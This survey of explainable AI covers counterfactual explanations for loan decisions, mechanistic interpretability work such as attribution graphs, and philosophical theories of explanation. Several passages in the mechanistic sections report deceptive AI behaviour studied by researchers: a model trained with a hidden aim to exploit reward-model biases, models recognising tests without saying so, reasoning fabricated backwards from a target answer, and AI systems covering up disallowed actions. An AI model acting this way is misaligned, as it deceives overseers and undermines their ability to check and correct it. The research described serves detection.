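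For example, a hypothetical lender's model multiplies an applicant's income in thousands of pounds by two and adds five points for each year in her current job. The lender requires a score of 100. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for two years scores 70. She would reach 100 if she earned £45,000 or had been in the job for eight years. If the median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and three years for time in the job, the first change has a distance of 15/10 = 1.5 and the second 6/3 = 2. The lender would therefore tell her about the income change, which has the smaller distance.

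In practice the program starts with a small λ and raises it. At 0.001, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best answer is an income of £32,500, which scores only 75. At 0.01 the best answer is £43,750, and at 0.1 it is £44,875. The program stops when the score is close enough to 100.

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what changes would give each of five students an average predicted grade. With an ordinary squared distance, some answers were absurd. One included a previous grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and others gave race fractional or negative values. With the weighted distance, and race restricted to the two values in the data, the answers became usable. Three students would have needed only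 a different exam score, but the answers for both black students also changed their race to white.

This last result is evidence that the prediction depended on race, so it shows how a counterfactual could help someone contest a decision. But as Wachter and colleagues warn, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the factors that affect the output.

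They argue that none of their three purposes requires an account of the model's internal logic. Even their small network had 941 weights, and leading networks of the time had more than ten million, while people can keep about seven items in working memory. An applicant who learns that her income decided the outcome can check whether the bank recorded it correctly, instead of going through everything the bank holds on her. The bank doesn't have to reveal its model or other customers' data. Somebody still needs access to the model to search efficiently for a counterfactual, but the applicant doesn't. Withholding the model from her seems reasonable for these purposes, because she can use a correct counterfactual without understanding how the computer found it, though she has to trust that it is correct.

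### Simplified models of a model

A year later, the same researchers criticised much of the rest of the field in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018). They observe that most XAI methods fit a simple model to a complicated one, often only for cases close to a single decision. They compare this to Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows these limits can use the approximation safely, but a borrower who receives a simplified model of her bank's model does not know where it stops being reliable, and may take it for an account of how the bank makes decisions in general.

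They illustrate the difficulty with an example from Tim Miller, who reviewed research on explanation in philosophy and psychology. Someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings concludes that it is a bee. If it had three wings, he would still think so, because it has probably lost one, but if it had two, he might decide that it was a fly. He would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. No single number can represent the importance of wings, because it depends on the size of the change and on the number of legs. A feature attribution for salary also depends on the comparison, as it did for the Titanic passenger, and it is unclear which other salary to use.

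According to Miller's review, people who want an explanation usually want to know why something happened instead of what they expected, and they are satisfied with one or two causes out of many. People also explain things in conversation, where the listener can object or ask for more. Mittelstadt and colleagues think counterfactuals fit this pattern better than simplified models do. A counterfactual refers to a definite alternative and mentions few features, and a computer can find it exactly, without approximating the model.

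The argument is persuasive about the danger of simplified models. Vredenburgh's high-level rules carry the same danger when they come from an approximation, and her free experts would need to know where the approximation fails. The case for counterfactuals is less complete, because Miller's evidence is mostly about everyday explanation and doesn't show that people refused loans do better with counterfactuals. A letter containing one counterfactual also lacks the back-and-forth of a conversation. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that a single alternative may be irrelevant to what the person wants to know, and they call for interactive methods that would let people question and dispute a decision.

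### Who chooses the counterfactual

The applicant with an income of £30,000 could have received a different explanation from the same model. If the lender had measured the spread of incomes among a different group of customers and got £6,000 instead of £10,000, the distance to an income of £45,000 would have been 2.5. The nearest change would then have been eight years in the job, at a distance of 2, which would have given her a reason to stay where she was rather than look for better pay.

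Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that choices like this give lenders a new power over the people they are supposed to be helping. A feature's spread in the data has no particular connection with how hard that feature is for a given person to change. The lender also has to decide which result the applicant wants. A counterfactual might tell her how to qualify for a loan at a high interest rate when she would accept only a low one, which would require different changes. The lender may try in good faith to guess which rate is right for her, or it could choose the rate that makes it the most money.

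A lender's omissions can matter more than what it includes. A search for easy changes tends to skip features that nobody can change, so it may hide that a decision depended largely on race. The bank that Martens and colleagues imagined deliberately withheld the counterfactual about being a man, but an automatic search could leave out such information without anyone intending it. Barocas and colleagues contrast counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US credit law requires, which can show an applicant what counted most against her even if she can do nothing about it. Mittelstadt and colleagues worry that institutions will choose explanations that discourage people from contesting decisions.

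Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and recommended giving people several different counterfactuals. An applicant who is told about both the income and the years in the job can decide which is more realistic. An interactive tool that lets her try out changes would be better still. But Barocas and colleagues point out that enough answers would allow someone to reconstruct the model, which a bank is unlikely to permit. Two answers would be enough in the invented example, because anyone who knew that the lender's rule was a straight line could draw it through those two points and work out who gets a loan.

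The lender could instead learn enough about each applicant to select the most useful counterfactual. It would need to know whether an applicant is ill, has a new baby or plans to go back to university. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her privacy to respect her choices. People give lawyers this kind of information, but lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, and lenders generally don't. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty for institutions that explain their decisions. They also recommend that these institutions disclose how they generate explanations, and that researchers study what people do after receiving one.

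More precise definitions are unlikely to remove the need for a choice. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) identifies five types of counterfactual, which fall into necessary and sufficient reasons. Necessary reasons are short and informative but don't always exist. In the loan example, neither a higher income nor more time in her job is necessary for the applicant, because either would be enough on its own. Sufficient reasons always exist, but there can be very many. Both kinds are generally intractable to compute outside restricted settings, such as models with only yes-or-no features.

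All this is a good reason not to let lenders choose counterfactuals alone and in secret, but a weaker reason to do without them, since a lender that explained nothing would have at least as much power and applicants would know less. Wachter and colleagues suggest that an institution could promise by contract to honour a counterfactual if someone satisfies it within a set time. This would at least make a bank more careful about what it told people, whether or not the advice would otherwise have worked.

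### Why the rule exists

The applicant might accept that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, but still ask why the lender counts six more years in the same job as equal to £15,000 of income. No list of inputs can explain that. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable if its rules are too complex to follow, and nonintuitive if its rules are clear but nobody can see why they should hold. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to someone based on the fruit she eats for breakfast. Even if a company disclosed that rule in full, she might still not understand why her choice of fruit should affect which shoes she is shown.

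Selbst and Barocas therefore think that counterfactuals are of limited use. Counterfactuals help people follow the rules, but they take the rules as given, and they shift responsibility for a bad result from the people who designed the system to the person it turned down. Wachter and colleagues' example of contesting a decision is about incorrect or missing data on an applicant's finances. It offers little help to someone whose data are correct but who thinks the bank should not use them that way.

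Looking inside the model would not necessarily help her either. Selbst and Barocas discuss a model of pneumonia patients, built by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital's records, because they watched their breathing, came in earlier and received faster treatment. Doctors could see at once that it would be dangerous to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. If the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead, they could not have told from the rule alone whether the link was a mistake or a discovery. Selbst and Barocas conclude that people also need to know how the developers built the model, including which options they considered and rejected, and recommend that developers document this.

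Wachter and colleagues could reply that they describe counterfactuals only as a minimal form of disclosure. They consider it desirable to understand why income became relevant, but not strictly necessary for contesting a decision. This is a fair defence of counterfactuals as one tool, but by making it they would concede that someone can receive a correct counterfactual and still lack an explanation she has good reason to want.

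Vredenburgh has a better answer, because her normative explanations include the reasons for a rule. These reasons are much easier to give when a person wrote the rule than when an algorithm found it in old records. A lender's best reason for using a learned rule may be that it has predicted repayment well so far. The applicant would then know the lender's reason and could accept or dispute it.

### Doubts about a general right

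Some philosophers think the whole demand is misdirected. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations call for something difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems, and recommends judging these systems by their outcomes instead. More recently, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg rejected a general right in "No right to an explanation". According to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a summary by MINT, the research group with which both are affiliated, they hold that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations sometimes serve important moral purposes.

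Taylor's objection is less damaging to Vredenburgh than it may seem, because nobody has to look inside a network to find an institution's reasons for adopting a rule. The objection is more serious when nobody can state the rule accurately. Studying outcomes also has a clear advantage for detecting discrimination, which is often invisible in a single case. Wachter and colleagues themselves expect large-scale statistics to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions.

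The same group's summary of a paper by Seth Lazar, MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, gives a further reason for disclosure. Lazar holds that the public must be able to know how governing power works and to challenge it if necessary. On this argument, an institution may owe an explanation to the public as well as to the person it refused. This would fit the Australian case, where campaigners publicised the method and individual claimants then used it.

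A system with good results overall can still treat one person wrongly. If a clerk enters a loan applicant's income as £30,000 instead of £45,000, the error will barely affect the lender's statistics. The applicant is the person most likely to notice it, if someone tells her that she was refused because of her income.

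## The view that explanations must describe the model's inner workings

A loan applicant can use a correct counterfactual without knowing how the model works, but the people who build the model or decide whether it is safe to use often need to know more. Counterfactuals and feature attributions do not describe how the model got from the input to the output. Supporters of mechanistic interpretability think an explanation of a model's behaviour must describe the internal computation that produced it.

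### What outputs leave open

Different computations can produce the same output. A language model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or it may have memorised a similar sentence from its training data. Someone who saw only the answer could not tell which, and a model that relied on a memorised sentence might fail on a less familiar city. Similarly, the classifier that labels everything orange a basketball labels basketballs correctly but would mislabel a pumpkin.

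A tester could discover the classifier's mistake without looking inside it by showing it a pumpkin, but only if the tester thought to try one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a model has far too many possible inputs to check them all. An account based only on behaviour must therefore either leave out large parts of the input space or treat many different inputs as alike. They would not rely on such an account when the stakes are high, especially in conditions unlike those tested.

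Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, use CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet, to illustrate the problem. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP would classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not predicted this. A feature attribution could show that the label mattered, but not why the model relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers traced the mistake to neurons in the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these neurons can predict the same mistake with other objects. Kästner and Crook point out that a similar weakness would be dangerous in a system that scanned for weapons at an airport.

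They describe most XAI research as a "divide-and-conquer strategy", in which researchers develop many separate methods and match each to a particular audience and situation. They accept that this often works. For example, LIME, a method that approximates a complicated model around a single case with a simple linear one, has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better. But they deny that a collection of such results adds up to an understanding of how the system works as a whole. Even methods that cover all of a model's data can fail to provide this understanding. A partial dependence plot, for instance, shows how the average output changes as one feature varies, but not how the model is organised.

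Kästner and Crook would rather study a complex model as biologists study an organism. Researchers would look for patterns in the model's activity, divide it into parts with different functions, locate those parts and experiment on them. Kästner and Crook concede that this may take much more time and work. Their argument that separate input-output explanations miss the model's organisation is convincing. But CLIP is not very good evidence that people need to understand the whole model, because knowing about one group of neurons was enough to predict the mistake, even though most of the model remained unexplained.

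Looking inside a system may also be the only way to discover that it has a reason to mislead people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine an AI that advises someone to buy a certain stock. Good past advice would be weak reassurance if the system gave it to gain trust. The buyer would want to know whether the recommendation was based on facts about the company or on some aim of the system's own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers can't fully set the limits of an opaque system's behaviour, so organisations keep such systems out of many financial and safety-critical uses where a few mistakes could do great harm.

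### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation of a neural network belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions. It must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation describes the network, not the software around it. A chatbot combines a language model with a rule for choosing the next word, and perhaps a search tool or several other models. Requiring model-level explanations excludes those that rely on the reasoning a chatbot writes out before its answer, since they concern the whole system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say researchers settled on models rather than systems for historical reasons, and they regard this as a real limitation because systems are what act in the world.

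An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. If someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen, they give a sequence of causes, but the explanation is not ontic because the aether does not exist. The condition also excludes useful fictions, such as a rule of thumb that helps people predict a network's output but doesn't correspond to anything inside the network. Many of the simplified models that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticised would fail this condition.

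A causal-mechanistic explanation describes, step by step and without gaps, how the parts of a system produce the result. For example, a metal rod expands when heated because its atoms vibrate more vigorously and so sit further apart on average. Saying that the rod expanded because all metals expand when heated cites a general law but leaves out the mechanism. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" also falls short, because it refers to something real but gives no steps. The definition also excludes correlations and explanations by purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood.

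A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that an experiment could show to be wrong. An account of a network would explain nothing if it were consistent with every possible result.

To meet this standard, an explanation must match the model's internal steps as well as its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that it also matches what happens in between. At every layer i of the network, the activity sᵢ predicted by the explanation should be close to the actual activity xᵢ. The explanation "Texas, then Austin" would be behaviourally faithful to a model that had memorised the sentence, but not explanatorily faithful.

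A full record of the model's arithmetic is always available as an explanation, and it matches the model at every layer. It is even a formal proof that this input gives this output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't consider it a good explanation, because it is neither short nor illuminating. A good explanation has to leave things out, and how much depends on what people want to do with it. Someone who has to guarantee the behaviour of a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who only wants to monitor it. Even if there is a fact about what the model computed, then, the best description of it depends on who is asking, which is a significant concession for this view.

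### From Dallas to Austin

The most detailed demonstration of such an explanation comes from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model, completes the sentence about Dallas. Many neurons in such models respond to several apparently unrelated things, so the researchers could not read the answer from them directly. Instead, they trained a replacement for parts of the model, made of units that more often correspond to something recognisable. Researchers call these units features, meaning patterns of internal activity rather than items of information such as age or income. The replacement had 30 million features. To label a feature, the researchers looked at the text that activated it.

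Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. A language model processes text in layers, most of which contain a block of neurons. The replacement learns to reproduce the output of every block while using as few internal features as possible. Training makes this total as small as it can:

loss = Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + sparsity penalty

Here yₗ is the output of the neurons in layer l, and ŷₗ is the replacement's attempt to reproduce it. The penalty rises as more internal features become active, which pushes the replacement towards explaining each input with a small number of them. For a given prompt, the researchers then calculate how much the earlier internal features contribute to a later one:

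hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

The total input to the later feature, t, is hₜ. Each earlier feature, s, contributes its activity, aₛ, multiplied by the weight connecting it to t, wₛₜ. An earlier feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 3 contributes 6, and a negative weight reduces the total. Drawing every contribution as an arrow produces what the researchers call an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.

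In the graph for the Dallas sentence, internal features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Together with features for the word "capital", these activate features that make the model more likely to output "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. The model therefore reasoned in two steps and took a shortcut at the same time, which nobody could have learned from the word "Austin" alone.

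The explanation was still a hypothesis, because the replacement might work differently from Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Haiku named something that was not a capital.

They then gave the model the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and identified the internal features for California. They ran the Dallas sentence again, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt still said Dallas. There would be no reason to expect this result if the Texas features had accompanied the original answer without helping to cause it.

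The swap also supports the claim that these features represent Texas. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activity must carry information about what it represents, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the activity misrepresent it. Making Haiku treat Dallas as a city in California is an example of misrepresentation.

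This is a causal explanation in the same sense as an explanation of a shipwreck. The researchers changed one thing, kept the prompt the same and observed a different result. Their experiment explains Haiku's output, but it does not explain why Austin is the capital of Texas, which is a matter of nineteenth-century politics.

Researchers have since found the same intermediate step in other models. *MicroLens* (2026) repeated the swap in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and also got "Sacramento". The paper used a tool that shows which concepts a model represents at each layer. At the last word of the prompt, Texas appeared among the top readings at layer 23 and Austin only at layer 26. When the swap was made at another position, the model named a state instead of a capital. *ADAG* (2026) intervened on groups of components in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After it intervened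 on the group labelled "capital city first token", the model gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4 per cent.

A single well-studied example could be unusual, so *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested 100 two-step questions about capitals, half involving US states and half countries, and used language models to do the labelling. The procedure found a group of internal features for the intermediate state or country for 97 of the questions. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activity made that answer more likely.

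### How much the method covered

These questions about capitals are unusually easy to study. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also takes as given how the model moves information from one word to another, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence but not why.

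The replacement is also a fairly rough copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest replacement for a different, much smaller model with 18 layers, and its most likely next word matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. They can add corrections that make the outputs match exactly for any one prompt, but nobody can interpret those corrections. They include the corrections partly to show how much of the computation the explanation leaves out.

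Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond, because it had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing any explanation against specific alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

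The Dallas result holds up fairly well against this criticism. Almost any disturbance might stop a model from outputting "Austin", but a meaningless pattern seems unlikely to make it output "Sacramento". An explanation supported only by a convincing graph, without a similarly specific prediction, deserves much less confidence.

### Detecting hidden aims

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden aim. During training, a separate program called a reward model scores a language model's answers. Anthropic taught its model about a set of supposed biases in reward models and trained it to give answers that those biases would favor. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

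Internal features for these biases were active whenever the model talked with a user, even if the subject was unrelated. Suppressing the features changed the soup ingredient from chocolate to "vegetables". But the graph showed that most of the influence towards chocolate came from a more general habit of mentioning it in connection with recipes. An observer who saw the odd answer and knew about the hidden aim would probably have overestimated the aim's effect.

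The test was favourable because the researchers knew what they were looking for. They warn that their method would very likely miss important computations in a model whose aims they did not know, so a search that found nothing would be only weak evidence of safety. In another example, they saw the model start from a target answer and work backwards, inventing an intermediate value that would lead to it. Someone reading the model's written steps could easily have mistaken them for a genuine calculation.

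A newer method has been useful on a model that nobody had deliberately given a hidden aim. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a snapshot of internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented a situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. This matters because a model that recognises a test might behave differently outside it.

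The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. The descriptions also cover what the model represents at one moment, not the steps it took to reach an answer. They are not mechanism explanations on their own by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, but they could be very useful for finding such explanations.

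### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is also dissatisfied with post hoc explanations, but she proposes using interpretable models instead of reverse-engineering opaque ones. Kästner and Crook quote her complaint that such explanations "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing". In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions...*, Rudin argues that a simplified explanation must be wrong about some cases, because if it were always right, one could use it in place of the original model.

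Rudin also disputes the common assumption that readable models are less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will commit further crimes. On data from Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. A judge could read the list in under a minute and object to any part of it, such as its use of sex.

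Her case is strong for decisions based on a table of meaningful features, including many in lending. If a readable model does as well, it is hard to justify using an opaque one and then having to study how it works. But no one has built a system that can hold a conversation from a short list of rules, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a readable design may reduce performance somewhat. Lipton's warning about size also applies, since a long enough list of rules is no easier to follow than a network. As the Titanic table showed, a model can also be completely readable without explaining what happened to any passenger.

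### Whether a full account is possible or useful

A complete mechanism explanation of a large neural network may be unattainable. Lindsey and colleagues report that their most consistent finding is the model's complexity, and think an accurate description of it would need an overwhelmingly large graph. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider whether networks might also use "alien concepts" that no explanation could make understandable to people. They conjecture that at least most of what matters in a network's behaviour is understandable, but leave the arguments for this to future work. They accept that the programme cannot succeed if the conjecture is false.

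Experience with sparse autoencoders has made many researchers more cautious. Like Anthropic's replacement, a sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into a small number of recognisable features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders then available into a language model usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The features evidently left out much of what the model had learned.

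In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. The team tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds not in the detector's training data. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, did better than detectors built from sparse autoencoder features. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result removed one of the main practical reasons for wanting these features, though it doesn't prove that they were wrong, since a good explanation need not make the best detector.

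By December 2025 the team had adopted what Smith and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by measurable progress on concrete problems. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model could recognise that it was being tested, which made its good results hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers suppressed this recognition with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, and observed how the model then behaved. According to Nanda, this simple technique worked better than more complex ones. The researchers intervened inside the model without first needing a full account of its computation.

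Some recent evidence is more encouraging for the original programme. Cammarata's essay argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If so, they may be able to study the neurons directly, without an imperfect replacement. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports this, finding that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In one result cited by testingthewaters, removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. This could make mechanism explanations much easier to produce and more accurate, though the number of interactions to describe would still be enormous.

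Anthropic's change of priorities suggests that looking inside models has become more urgent, even as completeness has become less of a goal. Lindsey writes in the December 2026 update that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know what drove those decisions. The team now monitors models with tools that translate internal activity into text, but does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

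Another objection is that most people couldn't use a mechanism explanation. When Anthropic's method works, a trained researcher usually needs one or two hours to understand a single graph, and longer to test it. A refused applicant lacks the training and usually has no access to the model. Kästner and Crook could reply that she benefits if somebody else understands the model, just as airline passengers are safer because investigators read engineering reports. The European Union's AI Act also requires the human overseers of high-risk systems to understand what those systems can and cannot do, which may be impossible from input-output explanations alone.

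This is a good reason for someone to have an explanation of the model's inner workings, but a much weaker reason to say that nothing else counts as an explanation. For example, one accurate sentence was enough for the applicant whose income a clerk had entered wrongly.

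## The view that an explanation is an answer to someone's question

In 1958 the philosopher N. R. Hanson described how different people would state the cause of a road death. A physician would name multiple haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defect in the brakes, and a town planner the tall shrubbery at the turning. All of them could be right, and Hanson concluded that an event has as many causes as it has explanations. Some philosophers go further and argue that a fact is an explanation only when it answers a question that somebody asks in a particular situation. On this view, the loan applicant who asks about her income and the researcher who asks about neurons can receive different explanations of the same model, and both explanations can be correct.

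### One crash and its causes

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, uses Hanson's example to explain why philosophers could not agree on what makes something "the" cause of an event. Different philosophers had proposed the factor that people control most, a factor that they often can't control, the unknown factor and the factor that varies most. Van Fraassen thinks that no general rule picks out the cause, because which factor stands out depends on who is asking and why.

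He also argues that the answers cannot simply be combined. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and thinks the victim would have lived if someone had cut the shrubbery, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and thinks better brakes would have saved him. His argument seems slightly overstated, since both claims can be true and a coroner could put both in a report. But the coroner could not single out the brakes or the shrubbery as the cause without deciding what to take for granted.

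In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis imagines a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has its own causes, which have further causes, and so on. These include the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother, though hardly anyone would mention them. Lewis calls all this the event's causal history, and his main thesis is that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. People who blame the tyre, the drink or the driver's upbringing need not disagree about what happened. They are interested in different parts of the causal history, perhaps the most surprising part or the easiest to put right.

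An explainer can give this information by naming one cause, tracing a chain of causes or describing the general kind of process at work. Ruling something out can also be informative. Someone who asks why a CIA agent was in the room when a head of state dropped dead, and is told "just coincidence", learns that the recent history contains no plot. Nobody could give the whole history, so Lewis thinks of explanation as something people can have more or less of. He compares it to treasure from a shipwreck scattered over the sea bed, since every coin is worth having but nobody will find them all. An applicant's lost job, the late payments that raised her score and the calculation inside the model can all be parts of the history of one refusal.

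Lewis would call the complete truth about an event's causal history the whole explanation, even though nobody could know it. Van Fraassen denies that a whole explanation exists. On his view, a being who knew everything but had no particular interests could answer any question, but its information would not be an explanation, because information explains only in relation to someone's question, just as a person is a neighbour only in relation to someone else.

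The opposite view is that explanations exist in the world whether or not anyone asks for them. Wesley Salmon's *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989) describes this position, which holds that an explanation is whatever brought the event about. One of his examples is the illness that struck people who had attended a convention in Philadelphia in 1976, which nobody could explain properly until researchers identified a new bacterium. The bacterium was making people ill before anyone asked about it. Van Fraassen could agree that it was already a cause and say that it became an explanation only when someone used it to answer a question. The dispute is therefore partly about the word "explanation". But it matters when a developer claims to have *the* explanation of a model's output, because van Fraassen would ask which question it answers.

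### The parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a why-question as a set of three things:

Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

Pₖ is the topic, the fact the person is asking about. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason the person wants, such as the events that led up to the fact, somebody's motive or the purpose something serves. A direct answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that the topic is true, that the other alternatives in X are false, and that A is both true and relevant in the way R requires.

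The words of a question rarely state the contrast class or the kind of reason, so the listener must infer them from context. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean why Adam did it and not someone else, why he ate the apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it instead of giving it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer only to the last. A father who asks why the porch light is on usually wants to hear that the family is expecting company. But if he and his son are rewiring the house, he may fear a short circuit and want to know whether the current is reaching the bulb through the switch.

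Suppose the third-class passenger on the Titanic reached the boat deck on the port side, and his widow asks, "Why did he get no place in a lifeboat?" Each row after the first changes one part of a question in an earlier row to show what that part does.

| Topic | Contrast | Kind of reason | A right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| He got no place on the Titanic | A woman from third class who got one | How the crew chose | The order was to load women and children |
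| He got no place on the Titanic | A man from third class who got one on the starboard side | How the crew chose | The port-side officer took the order to mean women and children only, while the starboard officer also let men in |
| He got no place on the Titanic | The same man on the starboard side | Where the two men went | They came up on different sides of the ship |
| He got no place on the imaginary second ship | A woman from third class who got one | How the system chose | It ranked people by predicted survival, and her figure was 45.9 per cent to his 17.3 |

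Some why-questions need a correction instead of an answer because they presuppose something false. If the widow asks why the Titanic's boats were too full to take her husband, someone should tell her that many had empty seats. On the second ship, no man from third class got a seat, so it would be a mistake to ask why another third-class man got one and he didn't. Similarly, an applicant may ask a bank which features lowered her score too far when the bank refused her because of a blacklist. A program that automatically produces feature attributions will still give her a list of features.

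The theory also helps to make sense of the attributions. The Shapley values for the man in third class were −9.5 points for his sex and −5.5 for his class, compared with the average for everyone on board. His prediction is 28.6 points lower than that of a woman in third class, entirely because of sex, and 17.1 points lower than that of a man in first class, entirely because of class. All these figures are true of the same small table, but they differ because each uses a different comparison, which serves as the contrast class. If a program always compares people with the average, its explanations will often not answer the question someone asked.

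Van Fraassen's definition is too narrow because some explanations answer "how" questions rather than "why" questions. Salmon asks how there came to be mammals other than bats in New Zealand, and the answer is that people arrived in boats and later imported other mammals. This explains how the mammals got there without explaining why people came. Similarly, in Anthropic's study of the sentence about Dallas, the researchers wanted to know how the model got to "Austin". Conversely, someone who asks why a loved one died may already know the medical facts and want sympathy rather than an explanation. Neither kind of case seriously weakens the broader view that an explanation answers a question.

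### Better and worse answers

A relevant answer can still be a poor one. Van Fraassen suggests judging an answer by how likely it is to be true given everything else people accept, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other available answers. He is less confident in this part of the theory.

An answer can favour the topic without making it more probable. Van Fraassen imagines 1,000 possible events, of which the first occurred. Beforehand, each of the first ten has a probability of 0.099, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.01. Given the answer, the first event has a probability of 0.090 and each of the others has about 0.0009. The answer slightly lowers the probability of the event that occurred, but makes it about a hundred times as likely as any alternative, whereas nine of the alternatives had been just as likely before.

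His example of competing answers is about university admissions. A university admits a smaller proportion of women than of men, although each department admits them at about the same rate, because women tend to apply to departments that reject more people. Janet applied to study history and was rejected. Her sex seems to help explain the rejection, but once we know which department she chose, her sex makes no further difference to the probability, so the department is the better answer. A model with data on sex but not on departments could give her sex a large negative attribution, which would be accurate about the model but misleading about her rejection. Why women apply to the departments with the fewest places is a different question, and Janet's choice of history would not answer it.

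### How people explain things to each other

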